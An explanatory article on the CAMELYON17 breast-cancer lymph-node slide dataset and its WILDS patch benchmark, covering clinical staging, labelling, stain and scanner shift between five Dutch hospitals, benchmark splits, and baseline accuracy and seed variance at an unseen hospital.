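# Hospital-to-hospital shift in the CAMELYON17 pathology benchmark and whether a model's uncertainty can be trusted under it

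## The task: finding breast cancer spread in lymph-node slides

CAMELYON17 is a public collection of 1,000 digitised microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Five medical centres in the Netherlands supplied the slides, and researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen released them for a 2017 competition to detect cancer automatically. The name is short for "cancer metastases in lymph nodes challenge", where metastases are deposits of cancer cells away from the original tumour. Machine-learning researchers have since turned part of the collection into a benchmark, a fixed dataset for comparing methods. They train a cancer detector on images from some of the hospitals and measure how well it works on images from another.

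### Why the lymph nodes matter

Breast cancer tends to spread first to the lymph nodes in the armpit, small glands that filter fluid draining from the surrounding tissue. Five-year survival falls from 99% for cancer still confined to the breast to 85% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 26% once it has reached distant organs, according to figures cited in the paper that describes the dataset, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018).

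To check the nodes, a surgeon injects a blue dye, a radioactive tracer or both near the tumour and removes the first node that the substance reaches. This sentinel node is the one most likely to hold any cancer cells that have escaped. A pathologist examines thin sections of it under a microscope. The findings go into the TNM system, the international scheme for describing how far a cancer has spread, in which T stands for the size of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant metastases. An N category based on microscopic examination is called the pN-stage, with p for "pathologic".

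The pN-stage depends on how many nodes contain cancer and on how large the deposits are. Pathologists sort deposits into three sizes:

- A macro-metastasis is larger than 2 mm.
- A micro-metastasis is larger than 0.2 mm, or has more than 200 cells, but is no larger than 2 mm.
- Isolated tumour cells are single cells, or clusters no larger than 0.2 mm or with fewer than 200 cells.

The Royal College of Pathologists still used the same limits in its November 2024 reporting guidance. A node that contains only isolated tumour cells does not count as positive, although pathologists must report the cells if they find nothing larger. The counts and sizes help determine whether the surgeon should clear the remaining nodes from the armpit or can safely leave them, according to *Reporting of Surgically Removed Lymph Nodes*.

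Fewer patients now need a sentinel lymph node biopsy, but the slides still have to be read for those who do. The American Society of Clinical Oncology no longer recommends routine biopsy for postmenopausal patients aged 50 or over who have a small, hormone-sensitive tumour of low or intermediate grade, a clear ultrasound of the armpit and breast-conserving treatment, according to OncoDaily's *ASCO Guideline update*. In a trial with 1,574 evaluable patients, cancer returned in the regional nodes of 0.5% of those who had the biopsy and 1.2% of those who skipped it, which was not a statistically significant difference, according to AACR's *Can Some Breast Cancer Patients Skip MRI or Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy?* (2025).

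Reading these slides is slow, and pathologists miss metastases. Litjens, Ciompi and van der Laak (2022), in *A Decade of GigaScience*, describe the job as a search among millions of cells for clusters that may be very small. A sentinel node needs sections from at least three depths, and a deposit can be a single cell. Invasive lobular carcinoma is harder to find because it typically spreads as scattered single cells. The case for automating part of the work rests on gains like those in an experiment by Steiner and colleagues, which the review *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes. Six pathologists read 70 digitised slides with and without an algorithm that outlined suspicious regions. They detected 83% of micro-metastases on their own and 91% with the algorithm.

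### From tissue to a labelled slide

Laboratory staff fix the removed node in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, cut it into slices a few micrometres thick and mount them on glass. They then stain the slices with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. This routine combination is called the H and E stain. A scanner photographs the whole slide at high magnification to produce a digital whole-slide image.

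These images are typically about 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, with each pixel roughly a quarter of a micrometre across, according to the competition report, *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* (Bándi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018). An image that size takes up about 56 gigabytes uncompressed and usually around 4 gigabytes compressed. The file also stores a series of smaller copies, each half the width and height of the one before, so that software can zoom out without loading the full image.

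The organisers took 200 slides from each of the five centres. They used pathology reports from 2006 to 2016 to include enough slides with each size of deposit, rather than sampling slides as they come in practice, where the great majority of sentinel nodes are free of cancer. Half of the slides were for training and half for testing.

Each slide is labelled by the largest deposit in it: negative, isolated tumour cells, micro-metastasis or macro-metastasis. The organisers published the labels for all 500 training slides and withheld those for the test slides. Officially, 318 training slides are negative, 36 contain only isolated tumour cells, 59 have a micro-metastasis and 87 a macro-metastasis, although the table in the dataset paper differs by a few slides per class. The initial labels came from the hospitals' own reports, and an experienced pathologist then re-examined every slide. When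 the H and E slide left doubt, the pathologist consulted a neighbouring section stained with an antibody for cytokeratin. Breast cancer cells contain this protein and the lymphocytes that fill a healthy node do not, so the antibody reveals clusters that are hard to see with H and E.

A slide label doesn't show where on the slide the cancer is. Recording that requires tracing every deposit by hand, and the organisers had outlines traced for only 50 of the 1,000 slides, 10 from each centre. A second observer checked each set of outlines. All patch labels in the later benchmark come from these 50 slides.

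Litjens and colleagues reviewed slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the reference labels and corrected the labels of 3 slides out of 1,399, a total that includes the 399 slides from the earlier CAMELYON16 competition. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, later reviewed the same 1,399 slides and removed 49, of which 26 showed the effects of earlier treatment and 12 were partly out of focus. They also judged many of the hand-drawn outlines inaccurate, so some apparent model errors on this data may be annotation errors.

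### The original competition

Teams in 2017 had to assign a pN-stage to each patient. Real patients have too many slides to share conveniently, and the mix of stages differs between hospitals, so the organisers invented patients. They grouped five slides from one centre, generally taken from different people, and treated them as five nodes of one person. This gave 200 artificial patients, 40 per centre. The CAMELYON17 task page lists five simplified stages:

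| Stage | Finding in the five nodes |
|---|---|
| pN0 | No tumour cells |
| pN0(i+) | Isolated tumour cells only |
| pN1mi | Micro-metastases, no macro-metastasis |
| pN1 | 1 to 3 positive nodes, at least one with a macro-metastasis |
| pN2 | 4 to 9 positive nodes, at least one with a macro-metastasis |

A patient might have one clean node, one with a macro-metastasis, two with micro-metastases and one with only isolated tumour cells. Three of the five nodes are positive and one of those has a macro-metastasis, so the stage is pN1.

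The organisers scored each algorithm with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the reference beyond what chance would produce. Number the stages 1 to 5. A patient whose true stage is i and whose predicted stage is j incurs a penalty of (i − j)², so an error of one stage costs 1 and an error of two stages costs 4. Let D_o be the average penalty over all test patients, and D_e the average penalty expected if predictions and true stages kept their overall frequencies but were paired at random. Then

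κ = (D_e − D_o) / D_e

A perfect algorithm scores 1 and a random pairing scores 0 on average.

The best single entry scored 0.8993 and put 76 of the 100 test patients in the right stage. Across the 500 test slides, it labelled 10 slides with micro-metastases and 4 with macro-metastases as negative, which Bándi and colleagues called unacceptable for clinical practice. It recognised only 11.4% of the slides with isolated tumour cells. The leading algorithms also produced false positives on rare harmless structures such as nerves, and the organisers suggested that estimating the model's uncertainty might help with these errors.

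Each of the five centres contributed 20 artificial patients to the training part of the competition and another 20 to the test part. Teams could therefore train on slides from all five, and the competition was not designed to measure performance at a new hospital. Of the twelve teams whose methods Bándi and colleagues describe, nine trained on all five centres, and the other three used only the CAMELYON16 slides, which come from two of them. Litjens and colleagues wrote that they were confident algorithms trained on the data would generalise well. They added that users could check this by leaving one centre out of training and testing on it.

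### The patch version

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark, *WILDS*, around that check. It consists of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in some realistic way. Its pathology dataset, CAMELYON17-WILDS, holds out whole hospitals for validation and testing. It also replaces the patient-level task with a much simpler one. The model receives a patch, a small square cut from a whole-slide image, and predicts whether the middle of the patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues made this change because slides of several gigabytes are awkward to work with and slide-level scoring is complicated.

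The path from a scan to labelled patches is easiest to follow for one of the 50 outlined slides.

1. The program opens the third-highest resolution level, where each side has a quarter of the original pixels. A slide of 100,000 by 200,000 pixels becomes one of 25,000 by 50,000, and a pixel now covers about one micrometre. (The WILDS paper gives a full-size slide as 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, which looks like a slip.)

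2. It moves a window of 96 by 96 pixels across the image in steps of 32 pixels. Neighbouring windows overlap, but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels lie edge to edge. A slide of this size has roughly 1.2 million window positions, many of them over bare glass.

3. It compares each central square with the pathologist's outline. If even one pixel of the square lies inside a tumour outline, the patch is a tumour patch.

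4. If the square contains no tumour, the program checks that there is something to see. An automatic brightness cut-off, Otsu's method, separates tissue from background. With at least 20% tissue in the square the patch counts as normal; with less, the program discards it.

5. It then balances the classes. Nearly all tumour patches stay. On the single slide that had more tumour patches than normal ones, the program dropped tumour patches at random until the numbers matched. Finally it draws normal patches at random until each hospital has equal numbers of both classes within each part of the benchmark.

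The result is 455,954 patches, or about 9,100 per slide. The 50/50 balance makes scoring easier but is far from what a pathologist sees, which matters when patch results are used to draw conclusions about patients.

The outer margin of a patch gives the model context but doesn't affect the label, so a patch with tumour only in its margin counts as normal. A patch on the rim of a deposit counts as tumour even when nearly all of its centre is healthy. A good model should be unsure about such patches, because a hand-drawn outline that is off by a few micrometres can flip the label.

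The central square of each patch is about 30 micrometres wide, and a round deposit 2 mm across covers around a hundred times as many of these squares as one 0.2 mm across. Most of the tumour patches therefore come from the large deposits that pathologists rarely overlook.

### What a model outputs and how to score it

A model for this task is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, here "tumour" and "normal". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labelled examples. The model then predicts the probability of tumour for each new patch and, by default, labels the patch "tumour" if that probability is above 0.5.

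Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. If the model gives a patch a tumour probability of 0.92, it predicts "tumour" with confidence 0.92. If the tumour probability is 0.08, it predicts "normal", also with confidence 0.92. With two classes, confidence never drops below 0.5. The simplest measure of uncertainty is one minus the confidence.

Accuracy, the official score of CAMELYON17-WILDS, is the share of patches that the model classifies correctly. A missed tumour patch and a false alarm count equally towards it, although missing a tumour is more dangerous. The false negative rate is the share of tumour patches that the model classifies as normal. If a model sees 100 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, misses 30 of the tumour patches and raises 2 false alarms, its accuracy is 84% but its false negative rate is 30%.

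Both numbers depend on the cut-off of 0.5, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour probability than a randomly chosen normal patch, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A model can rank patches perfectly and still classify them badly. Suppose the slide colours at one hospital lower the model's probabilities to 0.4 for every tumour patch and 0.1 for every normal patch. The AUROC is 1, but the model classifies every tumour patch as normal because 0.4 is below the cut-off.

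Data are in-distribution if they come from a hospital that supplied training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from any other hospital. In the baseline experiments of Koh and colleagues, average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the out-of-distribution test hospital than on held-back patches from the training hospitals.

A hospital that installs such a detector cannot measure this loss of accuracy without labels, and labeling takes up the pathologist's time that the software was supposed to save. But the model also produces a confidence score for every patch, which requires no labels. If confidence drops on the patches the model gets wrong, staff can send the doubtful cases to a person. If it stays high, the model's output for a missed metastasis looks the same as its output for healthy tissue. The question is therefore whether the model's uncertainty rises when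 its accuracy falls at a new hospital.

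## How the five hospitals differ, and how to divide them for training and testing

All five hospitals stain lymph nodes with hematoxylin and eosin, yet software can usually work out which hospital a patch came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested this with 20 pathology foundation models. These are large networks, pretrained on many unlabelled slides, that turn each patch into a list of numbers. For each of 20,400 patches in a CAMELYON benchmark, they found the patches with the most similar numbers and guessed the most common hospital among them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each hospital, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the models. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs also reached 0.91, so at least some of the differences between hospitals can be detected without pretraining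 on pathology slides.

If one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, a model can score well by recognising the stain or the scanner instead of the cancer. CAMELYON17-WILDS prevents this by balancing the classes within each hospital. However, most tumour patches come from the few slides with large deposits, so a model could still learn to associate the colours of those slides with tumour, which would be useless at another hospital.

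### What changes the image when the disease does not

A domain shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. In pathology, much of this difference arises before the slide is scanned.

Fixation in formalin links the proteins in the tissue and stops decay. Tissue that spends too little time in formalin loses detail in its nuclei and takes up dye unevenly. A thicker section puts more dyed material in the path of the light and has more overlapping nuclei. Hematoxylin stains tissue a deeper blue when the solution is stronger, the slide stays in it longer or the technician rinses less of it out. Eosin varies in much the same way, and the balance between the two dyes shifts the whole slide towards blue or pink.

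Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* that the same specimen often looks different when stained in different laboratories, and that pathologists easily disregard this variation while deep networks sometimes fail to. Stains also fade with age, and the CAMELYON17 slides come from different years at different hospitals, although Litjens and colleagues wrote that this did not affect the quality of the data.

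Each scanner has its own lamp, lens and sensor, and its software then adjusts white balance, contrast and sharpness. Manufacturers don't all encode colour in the same way. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022), a report on a competition to find dividing cells, illustrates the difference by showing the same image in the scanner's own colour space and in standard RGB.

Scanners also differ in magnification. A pixel in the original CAMELYON17 files covers 0.23 µm at Utrecht and 0.25 µm at LabPON, the pathology laboratory in Hengelo. WILDS shrinks every slide by the same factor, so a patch is about 88 µm wide at Utrecht and 96 µm wide at LabPON. A nucleus 10 µm across spans about 11 pixels at Utrecht and 10 at LabPON. MiniCAMELYON, a smaller patch collection that Chehab Lab published on Hugging Face in 2026, avoids this difference by rescaling each slide to 0.5 µm per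 pixel.

Finally, the released files use JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail and some colour information. The organisers converted most slides with their own open-source program, but the Philips files from LabPON needed a proprietary converter. Any traces these steps leave in the image are therefore also specific to a hospital.

### Stain colour as absorbed light

A stained section acts as a colour filter. White light enters, the dyes absorb part of it, and the scanner records how much red, green and blue comes out. The Beer-Lambert law relates the light that comes out to the amount of dye in its path:

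I = I₀ × e^(−OD), or equivalently OD = −ln(I / I₀)

Here I₀ is the brightness through clear glass, I is the brightness through the tissue, and OD is the optical density. Brightness falls exponentially as dye accumulates, but optical densities simply add up. For each colour channel c,

OD_c = h × H_c + e × E_c

where h and e (in this formula a quantity, not the base of the exponential) are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin in the light path, and H_c and E_c are how strongly a unit of each dye absorbs that colour.

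Suppose that one unit of hematoxylin has densities of 0.6 in red, 0.7 in green and 0.3 in blue, and that one unit of eosin has 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1. These are round numbers for illustration. A nucleus holds 1 unit of hematoxylin and 0.5 units of eosin, so its red density is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. A fraction e^(−0.65) = 0.52 of the red light gets through, which is 133 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The same nucleus under other conditions gives different pixels:

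| Condition | Optical density (red, green, blue) | Pixel value (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Original slide | 0.65, 1.20, 0.35 | 133, 77, 180 |
| Section 1.5 times as thick | 0.98, 1.80, 0.53 | 96, 42, 151 |
| Twice as much eosin | 0.70, 1.70, 0.40 | 127, 47, 171 |
| Scanner records 10% less red | 0.76, 1.20, 0.35 | 120, 77, 180 |

A thicker section multiplies all three densities by the same factor, so the nucleus gets darker. Extra eosin raises almost only the green density, which shifts the nucleus towards magenta. The scanner fault adds 0.105 to the red density everywhere on the slide, including the bare glass. These changes are all unrelated to cancer, although dark nuclei are one of the signs pathologists look for.

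Some classifiers work on optical densities directly. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, convert each colour channel with the formula above and replace any brightness below 1/256 with 1/256, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. They caution that the conversion doesn't by itself separate the two dyes or identify cells. Separating the dyes requires H_c and E_c, which vary with the laboratory's dyes and the scanner. The law also holds only approximately for stored pixels, because scanner software applies non-linear corrections. Methods that recolour slides to a common standard rely on the same equation.

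### Covariate, prevalence and labelling shift

Colour is only one of the things that can change between hospitals. Let X be the image and Y the label, tumour or normal. A hospital's data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

Each factor can differ between hospitals, and Zamanitajeddin and colleagues name the kinds of shift accordingly.

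- In covariate shift, P(X) changes: the images look different, for example because of another scanner.
- In prevalence shift, which they call prior shift, P(Y) changes: tumour is more or less common.
- In labelling shift, which they call posterior shift, P(Y | X) changes: annotators give different labels to the same image.

Another kind of shift is class-conditional shift, a change in P(X | Y) for one class, such as when the tumours at one hospital are of an unusual type. Several kinds of shift can occur together.

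Zamanitajeddin and colleagues conclude that CAMELYON17-WILDS contains only covariate shift. They reason that its equal class sizes rule out prevalence shift, and that telling metastasis from normal tissue is objective enough to rule out labelling shift. The argument about class sizes holds for the patches, but only because the program that built the benchmark balanced them. In the original collection, the mix of metastases varies between hospitals. Bándi and colleagues count 23 slides with micro-metastases and 12 with macro-metastases among the 100 training slides from Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem, compared with 5 and 26 among the 100 from LabPON. The difference in tumour prevalence between the benchmark and clinical use is far larger. According to the MiniCAMELYON description, sampling tissue uniformly from the slides gives well under 1% tumour patches, compared with 50% in WILDS.

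Such a gap matters even if the images look identical. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. With equal numbers of both, 90% of the patches it flags contain tumour. If only 1% of patches contain tumour, it flags 90 tumour patches and 990 normal ones out of every 10,000, so only about 8% of flagged patches contain tumour. A tumour probability that was accurate on the balanced benchmark would then be much too high.

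The case against labelling shift is weaker. The CAMELYON17 organisers warn in *Downloading the data set* that isolated tumour cells are not exhaustively outlined, although Bándi and colleagues describe the 50 sets of outlines as exhaustive. Any tumour cells that the annotators left out can end up in patches labelled "normal". Each hospital has ten outlined slides. Five of LabPON's contain only isolated tumour cells, compared with two each at Utrecht and Rijnstate, so such errors could be more common at LabPON. Nobody has measured the effect, but it is probably small because isolated cells occupy few patches.

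Class-conditional shift is also hard to rule out. *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* describes how the tumours at the five sites vary in form and stage as well as in colour. Each hospital has only three or four outlined slides with a macro-metastasis, and these supply most of its tumour patches, so one patient with an unusual tumour can change the distribution of tumour patches for the whole hospital. Covariate shift is the main difference in the benchmark, but some of the apparent difference between hospitals may come from a few patients.

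### Which scanner each hospital used

The slides were scanned on three types of machine. Radboud University Medical Center scanned its own slides and those of two other hospitals, while Utrecht and LabPON each used their own scanner.

| Hospital | Scanner | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud University Medical Center, Nijmegen | 3DHistech Pannoramic 250, at Radboud | 0.24 µm |
| Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital, Nijmegen | 3DHistech Pannoramic 250, at Radboud | 0.24 µm |
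| Rijnstate Hospital, Arnhem | 3DHistech Pannoramic 250, at Radboud | 0.24 µm |
| University Medical Center Utrecht | Hamamatsu NanoZoomer XR | 0.23 µm |
| LabPON, Hengelo | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | 0.25 µm |

The three hospitals with 3DHistech scans share a scanner type, so the differences among them come mostly from tissue preparation, staining and the patients themselves. Utrecht and Radboud differ in all of these and in the scanner. Utrecht did not scan slides for any other hospital, and the collection contains no second scan of the Utrecht slides on the Radboud machine, so there is no way to separate the effect of staining from that of the scanner.

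Separating the effects of staining and scanning would require scanning the same slides on more than one machine, as the organisers of the mitosis competition did. They scanned every slide on its assigned machine and again on a common reference scanner. The tissue and stain are identical in both scans, so any difference comes from scanning. Koh and colleagues, citing Tellez and colleagues, describe staining as the primary source of variation between the CAMELYON17 hospitals. That may be right, but the five hospitals' scans alone cannot establish it.

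### The official WILDS division

WILDS assigns three hospitals to training, a fourth to validation and a fifth to testing. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches were the most visually distinctive. The software package gives the four parts short names, listed in WILDS's *Get started*:

| Name | Patches | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| train | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals |
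| id_val | 33,560 | The same 30 slides |
| val | 34,904 | 10 slides from a fourth hospital |
| test | 85,054 | 10 slides from a fifth hospital |

The "val" data come from a different hospital than the training data, whereas validation data usually come from the same source. Koh and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, so their models benefited from the validation hospital's labels even though they never trained on its patches.

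The in-distribution part, "id_val", has a different weakness. Its patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and two horizontally neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area, so a model can train on most of the pixels it is later tested on. Accuracy on these patches is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a new patient at a familiar hospital, and a drop from "id_val" to "test" combines the effects of new slides and a new hospital. Koh and colleagues left out an in-distribution test set because, in practice, nobody has labels for a random selection of patches from a slide and none for the rest.

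Siddique and colleagues redivided the three training hospitals to address this. They trained on 271,010 patches from 20 patients, used 24,982 from three others for validation and kept 40,004 from another three as an internal test. The competition invented these patients, but the division still keeps each slide in one part. They used the other two hospitals only as external tests. A drop in performance from the training patients to the internal test reflects new slides, and a further drop at the external hospitals suggests an effect of the hospital. However, the internal test is small and lopsided, with tumour in only 24% of its patches.

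The lower accuracy on the test hospital seems to come from the shift, not from slides that are intrinsically harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy rose considerably, whereas one extra training slide should have helped little if the slides were intrinsically difficult.

### Matching the centre numbers to the scanners

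The released files identify each hospital by a centre number from 0 to 4. Siddique and colleagues checked the metadata against the official WILDS code and found centres 0, 3 and 4 in training, centre 1 in validation and centre 2 in testing. The patch counts match this split, with 34,904 patches from centre 1 and 85,054 from centre 2.

This has caused some confusion. A user who plotted the patches reported on GitHub, where the code is hosted, that the validation images in the WILDS paper resemble those of centre 4, not centre 1. The counts establish which patches belong to the validation set, so the paper's figure may show the hospitals in a different order.

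It is less certain whether the validation hospital shares a scanner with the training hospitals. Siddique and colleagues note that no authenticated list matches the centre numbers to hospital names, and two published accounts differ on the scanners. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, assign the 3DHistech scanner to centres 0, 1 and 3, the Hamamatsu to centre 2 and the Philips to centre 4. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) assigns one scanner to centres 0, 3 and 4, a second to centre 1 and a third to centre 2.

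What the official division tests depends on which account is right. If Mehrtens and colleagues are right, the validation hospital uses a scanner that also appears in training, while the test hospital uses a new one, so tuning on the validation hospital does not involve an unfamiliar scanner. If the other account is right, all the training slides come from one scanner type, and the validation and test hospitals each introduce a new one.

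Three clues support Mehrtens and colleagues' account of the scanners. First, Bándi and colleagues list the hospitals in their tables as Canisius-Wilhelmina, Rijnstate, Utrecht, Radboud and LabPON, and if that list is numbered from 0, the scanners match those that Mehrtens and colleagues report. Second, in the file list on Academic Torrents' *CAMELYON17*, the compressed folders for the 20 training patients of centre 4 average 4.4 gigabytes, against 12.3 for centre 3, which would be surprising if both centres' slides had gone through the same scanner and converter. Third, *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* shows that hospitals 3 and 5 have colour distributions quite unlike the others. If that numbering starts from 1, these are centres 2 and 4, the two whose scanners no other centre used.

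This evidence is not proof, and no published source settles the question. Someone with the files could probably settle it in minutes. Utrecht has eight training patients at stage pN0 and no other hospital has more than six, so counting the published stages by centre should show which centre number is Utrecht's. The pixel size stored with each slide should identify the scanner. Until someone publishes such a check, the account by Mehrtens and colleagues is more likely to be correct.

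### Other ways to divide the hospitals

Mehrtens and colleagues used their assignment of scanners to centres to build two train-test splits. In the weak shift, a model trains on centres 0, 2 and 4, which cover all three scanner types, and is tested on centres 1 and 3, which use the 3DHistech scanner already included in training. In the strong shift, it trains on centres 0, 1 and 3, which all use 3DHistech, and is tested on centres 2 and 4, which use Hamamatsu and Philips scanners. For in-distribution testing, they set aside the two whole slides with a middling tumour area from each training hospital. This is a stricter test than the "id_val" patches of WILDS, but it uses only six slides.

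The weak and strong shifts differ in the novelty of the test scanner, the number of scanner types in the training set and the test hospitals. The training set covers three scanner types under the weak shift and one under the strong shift. A lower score under the strong shift could therefore come from the new scanners, the narrower training set or harder slides.

Another approach is to train on four hospitals and test on the fifth, repeating until each hospital has been the test hospital once. This gives five results instead of one and removes the temptation to pick a convenient test hospital. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues used cross-validation over hospitals to compare 30 training methods. If Mehrtens and colleagues identified the scanners correctly, three of the five rounds test the model on images from a scanner it saw in training, and two test it on images from a new scanner.

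Training on a single hospital is the harshest option. With five hospitals there are 5 × 4 = 20 directed pairs of a training hospital and a test hospital. Direction matters because a model trained at Utrecht may work at Radboud while the reverse fails. Six of the pairs stay within the 3DHistech group, and the other 14 change the scanner. Running all 20 shows which hospitals are good to train on and which are hard to test on, but it gives up the main advantage of WILDS, that a model can learn from several hospitals what varies between them and what doesn't.

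| Division | Training centres | Test centres | New at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS validation | 0, 3, 4 | 1 | Hospital |
| WILDS test | 0, 3, 4 | 2 | Hospital and scanner |
| Weak shift | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3 | Hospital |
| Strong shift | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4 | Hospital and scanner |
| Four against one | Any four | The fifth | Hospital, and scanner for centres 2 and 4 |
| Directed pairs | Any one | Any other | Hospital, and scanner in 14 of 20 pairs |

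The last column assumes the scanner assignment of Mehrtens and colleagues.

### Why scores from different divisions do not compare

Two studies that report accuracy on CAMELYON17 at an unseen hospital can measure different things, because the test hospital and the number of training hospitals may differ. The meaning of "in-distribution" also varies. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes training on two of the three WILDS training hospitals and using the third for in-distribution results, although that third hospital is out-of-distribution by the usual definition.

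The patches themselves also differ. B2FIND, a catalogue of research data, describes the set behind the nuclear-mask study, which comes from the same 50 slides as WILDS but has larger patches. Other collections change the labelling rule as well:

| Patches | Width | What counts as tumour | Treatment of tumour edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | 96 pixels | Any tumour in the central 32 by 32 pixels | Tumour only in the margin counts as normal |
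| Mehrtens and colleagues | 256 pixels | Tumour over more than 25% of the patch | Standard training omits patches with less |
| Nuclear-mask study | 270 pixels | Any tumour in the central 90 by 90 pixels | No separate rule given |
| MiniCAMELYON | 512 pixels | Any tumour in the central third | Patches with tumour only in the margin are dropped |

Edge patches are often the hardest to classify, so the rule for handling them can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose they make up 10% of a test set, and a detector classifies 60% of them and 95% of the other patches correctly. Its accuracy is 91.5% on the full set and 95% without the edge patches. Dropping them also removes many of the doubtful cases that a test of uncertainty should contain.

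Results also depend on which slides are used for testing. In the weak shift of Mehrtens and colleagues, an ordinary network scored higher at the unseen hospitals than on the six slides held back from its training hospitals. The score averages accuracy as the model rejects a growing share of the patches it is least certain about. A new hospital is unlikely to make the task easier, so the slides must have differed in difficulty.

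Even within one division, the large number of patches can make results look more precise than they are. The 85,054 test patches in WILDS come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a stain, a scan and a tumour. Siddique and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole patients, eight from centre 1 and nine from centre 2. For an ordinary convolutional network at centre 1, this gave a 95% interval for the AUROC from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.87.

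## Accuracy at the unseen hospital, and what raises it

The usual reference point for the official WILDS split is a plain network that Koh and colleagues trained for the benchmark's 2021 publication. On average, it correctly classified 93.2% of held-back patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% of patches from the validation hospital and 70.3% of patches from the test hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing scores 50%, and the network's advantage over guessing was less than half as large at the test hospital as at the training hospitals. Later models do much better, more because of how they handle colour and how they are pretrained than because of sophisticated training algorithms.

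### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common network design for image classification, from random initial weights for five passes through the training patches. They chose the settings that worked best at the validation hospital, then repeated the training with 10 random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which determines the initial weights and the order of the patches, so runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data and method.

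Plain training minimises the average error over all training patches and ignores which hospital they came from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three algorithms that use the hospital labels:

- CORAL adds a penalty when the means and covariances of the network's internal features differ between hospitals.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on those features differs between hospitals.
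- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever training hospital currently has the highest error.

| Training method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

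The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the 10 seeds, in percentage points. None of the three algorithms beat plain training at the test hospital. One likely reason is that they can only penalise differences among the three training hospitals, and the test hospital differs in other ways. For CORAL and IRM, the search over settings picked the weakest penalties tried, so stronger ones did not help at the validation hospital either.

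A low score at a new hospital could mean that its slides are harder to classify. To test this, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set, then compared networks trained with and without it on the other nine slides. The added slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the hospital's total and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Average accuracy on the nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

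The networks trained with and without the extra slide were tested on the same patches, so the difficulty of those patches cannot explain the difference. The extra slide added examples of the test hospital's own staining and scanning to the training data. Accuracy still fell short of the 93.2% at the training hospitals, though Koh and colleagues think a single slide understates what training on this hospital could achieve. The benefit also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

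### Why one training run proves little

The standard deviation of 6.4 points describes how much single runs of plain training vary at the test hospital. The average of 10 runs is more precise. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

6.4 / √10 ≈ 2.0 points

With 10 runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors to either side, which gives 70.3 ± 4.6, or roughly 66% to 75%.

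The same arithmetic helps separate real differences in the table from chance. Group DRO's average has a standard error of 7.3 / √10 ≈ 2.3 points, so the standard error of the gap between it and plain training is √(2.0² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.1 points. The gap is only 1.9 points and could easily be chance. CORAL is 10.8 points behind plain training, more than three standard errors, so it did do worse here. IRM is 6.1 points behind, a little under two standard errors, so it is less certain that IRM did worse.

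With one run per method, such comparisons are close to worthless. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two runs of plain training that differ only in their seed will be at least 9 points apart about a third of the time. A researcher who trained 10 networks and reported only the best could expect to report about 80% accuracy without having improved the method. WILDS therefore asks for 10 seeds on this dataset, compared with three on most of the others. More seeds don't make up for the small number of test slides, however, because every run is tested on the same ten.

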